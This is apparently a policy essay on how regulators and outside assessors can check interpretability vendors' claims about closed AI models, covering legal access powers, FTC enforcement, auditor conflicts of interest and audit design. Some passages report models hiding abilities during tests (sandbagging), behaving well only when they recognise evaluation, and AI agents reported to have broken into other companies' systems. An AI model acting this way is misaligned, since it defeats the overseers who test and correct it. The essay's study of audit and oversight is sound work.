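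Outsiders could repeat most of this work because the data and the starting models are public, though they might have to train their own SAE, and the largest models would be expensive to use. Goodfire has put its groups of examples online in a viewer that marks whether each result has the same sign in both halves of the data. The most useful addition would be an inexpensive baseline in which a language model reads the same pairs and predicts what training will change. Goodfire argues that the language model would have to guess, and anyone with the data could measure how accurate those guesses are.

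Nobody seems to have published a reproduction yet, although other researchers do use Ai2's releases. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes an attempt to trace a model's social reasoning to individual training documents. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), which used the same 260,000 pairs, shows how difficult tracing can be. It reports that preference training shifted which brands Olmo models recommended, yet in the whole dataset the preferred answers named the favoured brand only three times and the rejected answers once. The preference must have come from something less direct than examples that praise the brand. A keyword search would have missed that source, so this case would be a good test of whether Goodfire's method can find more than a search can.

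## What regulators and outside assessors can check

Most developers keep their weights and training data private, so outsiders can check a claim about the inside of a model only if the developer lets them in or a law compels it to. Suppose a developer announces that an interpretability vendor has examined its new model and found no hidden goals. Someone who doubts this needs access to the model and the skill to test the vendor's method. To discourage the next false claim, someone also needs the power to punish this one. In December 2026, different bodies hold different parts of this:

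| | See inside a closed model | Test a vendor's claim | Punish a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Probably, by law | Yes, with its own staff or appointed experts | The developer's, but not the vendor's |
| UK AI Security Institute | If the developer agrees | Yes | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | If the developer agrees | Yes | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Not routinely | It can demand the vendor's evidence | Yes |
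| California's attorney general | Not routinely | Not routinely | A large developer's, about catastrophic risk |
| Outside assessors | If the developer agrees | Within the agreed terms | Only by publishing |

### The European Commission

The Commission has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has enforced the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include all the well-known chatbots. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Act's higher maximum of 7% is for prohibited uses of AI. In September a Commission spokesman said it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU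 droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

These powers less clearly cover weights and activations. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission request access through an API (the interface programmers use to send a model messages) or other technical means, including source code. It doesn't mention weights, but the law firm CMS reported that a draft of the detailed rules did, along with the infrastructure that hosts the model. The final rules took effect on 10 August and cover the technical means of access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can therefore probably demand weights when it has good reason to, and anyone who can run the model from its weights can compute the activations.

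The European Commission can inspect a model only if it shows that the developer's documents were insufficient to judge compliance, or that it is investigating a systemic risk. Enforcement also starts later for older models. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives a start date of August 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025.

The European Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and its implementing regulation covers how it selects them. A scientific panel can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a model if at least a simple majority of its members agree. Panel members must be independent of AI providers, which could exclude some of the people who know interpretability tools best. Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire, for example, and OpenAI reportedly pays the company.

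The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. They also have to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and much else, so they are unlikely to repeat many vendors' experiments. The office started by asking developers for information, and sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a whistleblowing channel and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other companies' systems.

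The whistleblowing channel may be the easiest way to check a vendor's claim, because an engineer who saw the vendor's tool miss a fault could report a problem that the AI Office might need months of testing to discover.

The Commission can fine a developer for supplying incorrect or misleading information, but these fines don't apply to a vendor that only sells it tools. If a developer answered a request with a vendor's mistaken report, the developer would risk the fine. That gives it a reason to check the vendor's work, or to require in the contract that the vendor compensate it for mistakes.

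### Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute is a research body inside a government department, and it tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. In 2025 it reported having more than 100 technical staff, many more than the EU's evaluation unit.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Jordan Taylor, Sid Black and colleagues, describes an exercise in which one team trained models to hide their abilities during tests and another team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Tests of the models' answers failed because the models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Methods that read activations looked more promising but still weren't dependable. Training a model on correct answers often revealed hidden abilities, but the same training can improve a model that was hiding nothing and make it appear to have been sandbagging. A government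 with skilled staff and full access to weights might therefore still be unable to confirm a vendor's claim that a model is hiding nothing.

The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, under a different name. Its public reports, such as its 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, have mostly measured what models do. The think tank IAPS, in *Evaluation Awareness*, judged that CAISI, METR and Apollo all lacked the time and model access to test rigorously.

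A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice, because the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether government testers look at activations. Customers learn little when a developer mentions such a test in its advertising.

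Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that Americans should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith".

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they don't have to hire any. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A false claim that a model has no hidden goals could fall under that ban. But the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a developer could argue that it reasonably trusted its vendor. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and allows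 penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

More laws may follow, as California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys the American bills, executive actions and industry plans.

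### Why assessors want to see inside the model

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, makes the best-known case for giving auditors deeper access. An auditor with black-box access can only send messages to a model and read its answers. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible messages, so an audit that finds no problems may have missed the messages that would reveal them.

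White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient because the auditor can calculate how each small change to a message would affect the answer and use that to choose the next change, instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a safeguard removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documents, training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

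Apollo, which took part in that research, gave a further reason in a short post about the paper. It wants to establish both how a model behaves and why. More recently, Apollo Research (2026) argued that models that recognise tests could behave well only during them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed its standard tests until Anthropic's researchers altered its activations, which an auditor with black-box access could not have done.

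AuditBench supports a more modest version of the argument, because two of its most useful techniques, having the model continue raw text and writing the first words of its answer for it, don't read activations. Regulators could ask for these two kinds of access first, since neither puts the model's weights at risk. But to check a vendor's claim about a particular feature or neuron, an outsider has to be able to measure that feature or neuron.

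Developers have real reasons to refuse outside assessors access to model weights and training documents. A rival or foreign government that stole a leading model's weights would gain years of work, and each extra copy of the weights has to be protected. Training documents can reveal trade secrets even if the weights aren't shared. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, says outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, because a developer's own staff know the system best. When the European Commission consulted on its evaluation rules, the trade association CCIA Europe (2026) asked for "significant improvements" to the draft.

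Assessors can avoid many of these risks by sending the test to the model. Suppose a regulator wants to check a vendor's probe on a model with a trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights take up

10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

A regulator could have the developer run a probe on 10,000 messages and return one number for each, about 40 kilobytes in total, without sharing the model's weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss safeguards for remote evaluations of this general kind, which examine more than a model's answers.

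The drawback is that the developer sees the test and could tune the model to those messages or train against the probe. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this a problem of mutual privacy, because evaluators need to protect their test sets and developers need to protect their models. The regulator also has to trust that the developer ran the probe on the right version of the model. Staff working on site could confirm this, which is one advantage of embedded assessment.

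### What the law accepts as an explanation

No major AI law appears to require interpretability evidence from developers or set a standard for judging it. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives examples of suitable evaluations, including benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and tests on models with planted behaviours. A developer can comply with the code without explaining anything about its model's internals.

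US credit law comes closest, since lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons. But the official commentary on the rule says lenders may choose their own method for selecting those reasons and describes two that would be acceptable. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The two can give different answers:

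| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 40 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 27 | 30 |

Debt is the main reason under the first method, because the applicant falls 12 points short on debt and 8 on income. Income is the main reason under the second, because the gap is 20 points on income and 15 on debt. Both answers are lawful and arithmetically correct.

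This leniency works for a credit score, where anyone with the scorecard can see how the points add up. But if a regulator accepted "various methods" for explaining a language model, vendors could pick whichever gave the most reassuring answer. A strict standard could be worse for now, because it might force developers to buy explanations that nobody can verify. It would be safer to require evidence about the explanation, such as how it compares with a simple baseline and how the method performs on planted behaviours.

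### False advertising

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising without knowing how an AI model works. An advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. A company must also have a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before making it. For technical and scientific claims, this often means objective tests by qualified people, using methods that experts in the field generally accept.

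Evolv sold AI-powered scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024, the FTC accused it of falsely claiming that the scanners would detect weapons while ignoring harmless items. In one school, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which a student used to stab another student. When staff raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false-alarm rate reached 50%, according to the FTC. Evolv settled, agreeing not to make unsupported claims about its scanners' abilities and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

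An outside test hadn't protected those schools. BBC News reported in 2022 that a sports-security centre at an American university had found the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. This finding appeared in a private version of the centre's report but not in the public one.

The Workado case, from April 2025, is closer to interpretability. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC said an independent test on general text had found it 53% accurate. If half of those texts were written by people, guessing would have scored 50%. The tool was trained mainly on academic writing, although Workado claimed a much wider range that included blog posts and Wikipedia. Workado agreed to an order requiring it to keep evidence for its future accuracy claims and to notify customers. The FTC has no general power to fine a company for a first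 deceptive claim, but a company that breaks such an order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation.

The FTC could readily apply this standard to an interpretability monitor. If a vendor advertised that a probe caught 93% of attacks, the agency could ask for the test, check whether it resembled how customers use the probe, and have an expert repeat it.

Claims to explain a model's behavior are harder to check, but the FTC would not have to prove that an explanation was false, which may be impossible. It could instead show that the vendor had no adequate evidence when it made the claim. For example, a vendor might advertise that its software "shows why your model refused a request" after only asking a language model to name some features. The vendor would then have to defend that evidence. It might reply that the field has no generally accepted test of an explanation, but that would be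 a reason to make a weaker claim. Vague slogans such as "understand your AI" would probably escape challenge because they promise nothing measurable.

Research papers get more protection from false-advertising claims than advertisements do. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a US appeals court rejected a drug company's false-advertising claim over a rival's scientific article. It held that conclusions about an unsettled scientific question were not grounds for damages if the authors had described their data and methods accurately and hadn't faked the data. A vendor that publishes a debatable result in a paper, with all the conditions under which it holds, is therefore much safer legally than one whose sales page omits them.

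The rules that apply to a claim also depend on its audience. Misleading claims in a funding round can amount to securities fraud, even at a private company. In 2025, US authorities charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with telling investors that AI completed purchases when people did most of the work. In the EU, national courts and authorities can order a company to produce evidence for factual claims in its advertising to other businesses.

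There seem to have been no public enforcement cases over interpretability products. The market is small, its customers are often experts, and few people complain about a claim that nobody can check. The FTC has also become less eager to restrict AI companies. In December 2025 it cited the Trump administration's AI policy when it cancelled an order against Rytr, which made an AI writing tool.

### AEF-1 and conflicts of interest

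Where the law gives outside assessors no access, they have to negotiate for it, and some have agreed on minimum terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside assessors that Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1 in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. AEF-1 is a standard and checklist for independent evaluations, which evaluators use to report the conditions they worked under. Its requirements include that the developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and that the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its OpenAI pilot.

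The data scientist Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps:

- The checklist has a question about staff who work for the developer or its direct competitors now, but not about recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. The scientific journal PNAS counts competing interests from the previous four years.
- The ban on control covers the developer under evaluation, but not its competitors. Two American heart associations let experts with ties to a competing product join a discussion but not vote on the resulting advice.
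- No rule can remove an evaluator's fear of losing access next time.

Goodfire falls into the second gap. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it when assessing OpenAI, but would not bar Goodfire from doing the assessment. That seems reasonable for a small stake with no special rights, and no public evidence shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

Bak-Coleman also points out that one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR assessed the company. METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question about current employment. The checklist was too narrow to cover the job talks, but METR disclosed them elsewhere, and Bak-Coleman links to those disclosures.

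In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a stricter list for embedded work. It had more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The list would bar embedded evaluators from having other significant business with frontier developers or accepting payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for access like that of highly privileged employees, protection from retaliation, and publication subject only to limited, temporary redactions. Three of Transluce's leaders signed it in a personal capacity. Two months later Transluce accepted narrower access at OpenAI and a ban on publishing results from internal models, which suggests that even a well-known assessor has little bargaining power.

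METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report* that its need for good relations with companies affected the design of the exercise and some of its judgements. Until it approved the release of its private information, any of the four participating companies could withdraw without the public knowing. METR seldom contested redactions, avoided obvious comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It still stands by its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements.

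METR itself reports that its incentives changed what it published, which makes this some of the best available evidence of such an effect. METR doesn't sell interpretability tools, but a vendor that needs access to the same few companies faces the same pressure, and usually has money at stake too.

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The report lists the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check it.

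### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from Indian factories. The state of Gujarat required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly moved about half of them to a new system with these features:

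- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central fund.
- Engineers visited some plants again soon afterwards and repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The researchers' own measurements put the true figure at 59%, so the auditors had missed at least 52 of every 59 plants over the limit.

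Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the false reports were due more to the incentives than to a few dishonest auditors.

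The researchers introduced the main changes together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. That matters for AI because some of the changes would be much easier to copy than others.

Repeat measurements would carry over well to monitors. Suppose an assessor reports 100 test results, five of them false, and a second team repeats 20 at random. The chance that it repeats at least one of the false ones is

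1 − (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.68

An assessor that expects to work for years would be foolish to take that risk often. A second team could repeat the experiment behind an explanation but might not be able to tell whether the interpretation was right.

Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had plenty, but OpenAI named only four embedded assessors, each with a different speciality. Central payment would still leave AI developers in control of access, whereas the plants in Gujarat couldn't refuse their auditors entry because the regulator required the audits. A voluntary scheme for AI would lack that requirement, which made random assignment and central payment possible in Gujarat.

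### Graded audits and who would pay for them

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author runs the nonprofit auditor AVERI, proposes grading audits by how much confidence they justify. It defines four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more private information and examine the company as well as its models. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

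Grades would help customers interpret a statement that a vendor had examined a model. At the lowest grade, the auditor might have taken the developer's word that the vendor saw the version now on sale. At higher grades, the auditor would have relied less on such assurances. The grade wouldn't show whether the vendor's interpretability method works, so customers would need to find that out separately.

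Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold. This suits interpretability, since further training can change how a model represents a concept even if the developer doesn't change the model's public name. To maintain standards, they propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board the United States set up to oversee accounting firms after the Enron scandal. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of the paper's contributors work for Apollo, METR and Transluce, which could gain work from mandatory audits, so it is sensible to audit them too.

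These proposals would need many more auditors than exist. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14. Its donors included employees of leading AI companies, whom Brundage described as people "who know where the bodies are buried". Donations from individuals give a company less control over an auditor than a contract would, but they aren't dependable funding for regular audits of a whole industry.

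Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own body, could start it. That would provide money quickly, but if the Forum also chose the assessors, developers would still collectively control who assesses them, even though no developer would choose its own assessor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. This is closer to the Gujarat experiment, especially if the clearinghouse also assigned the work.
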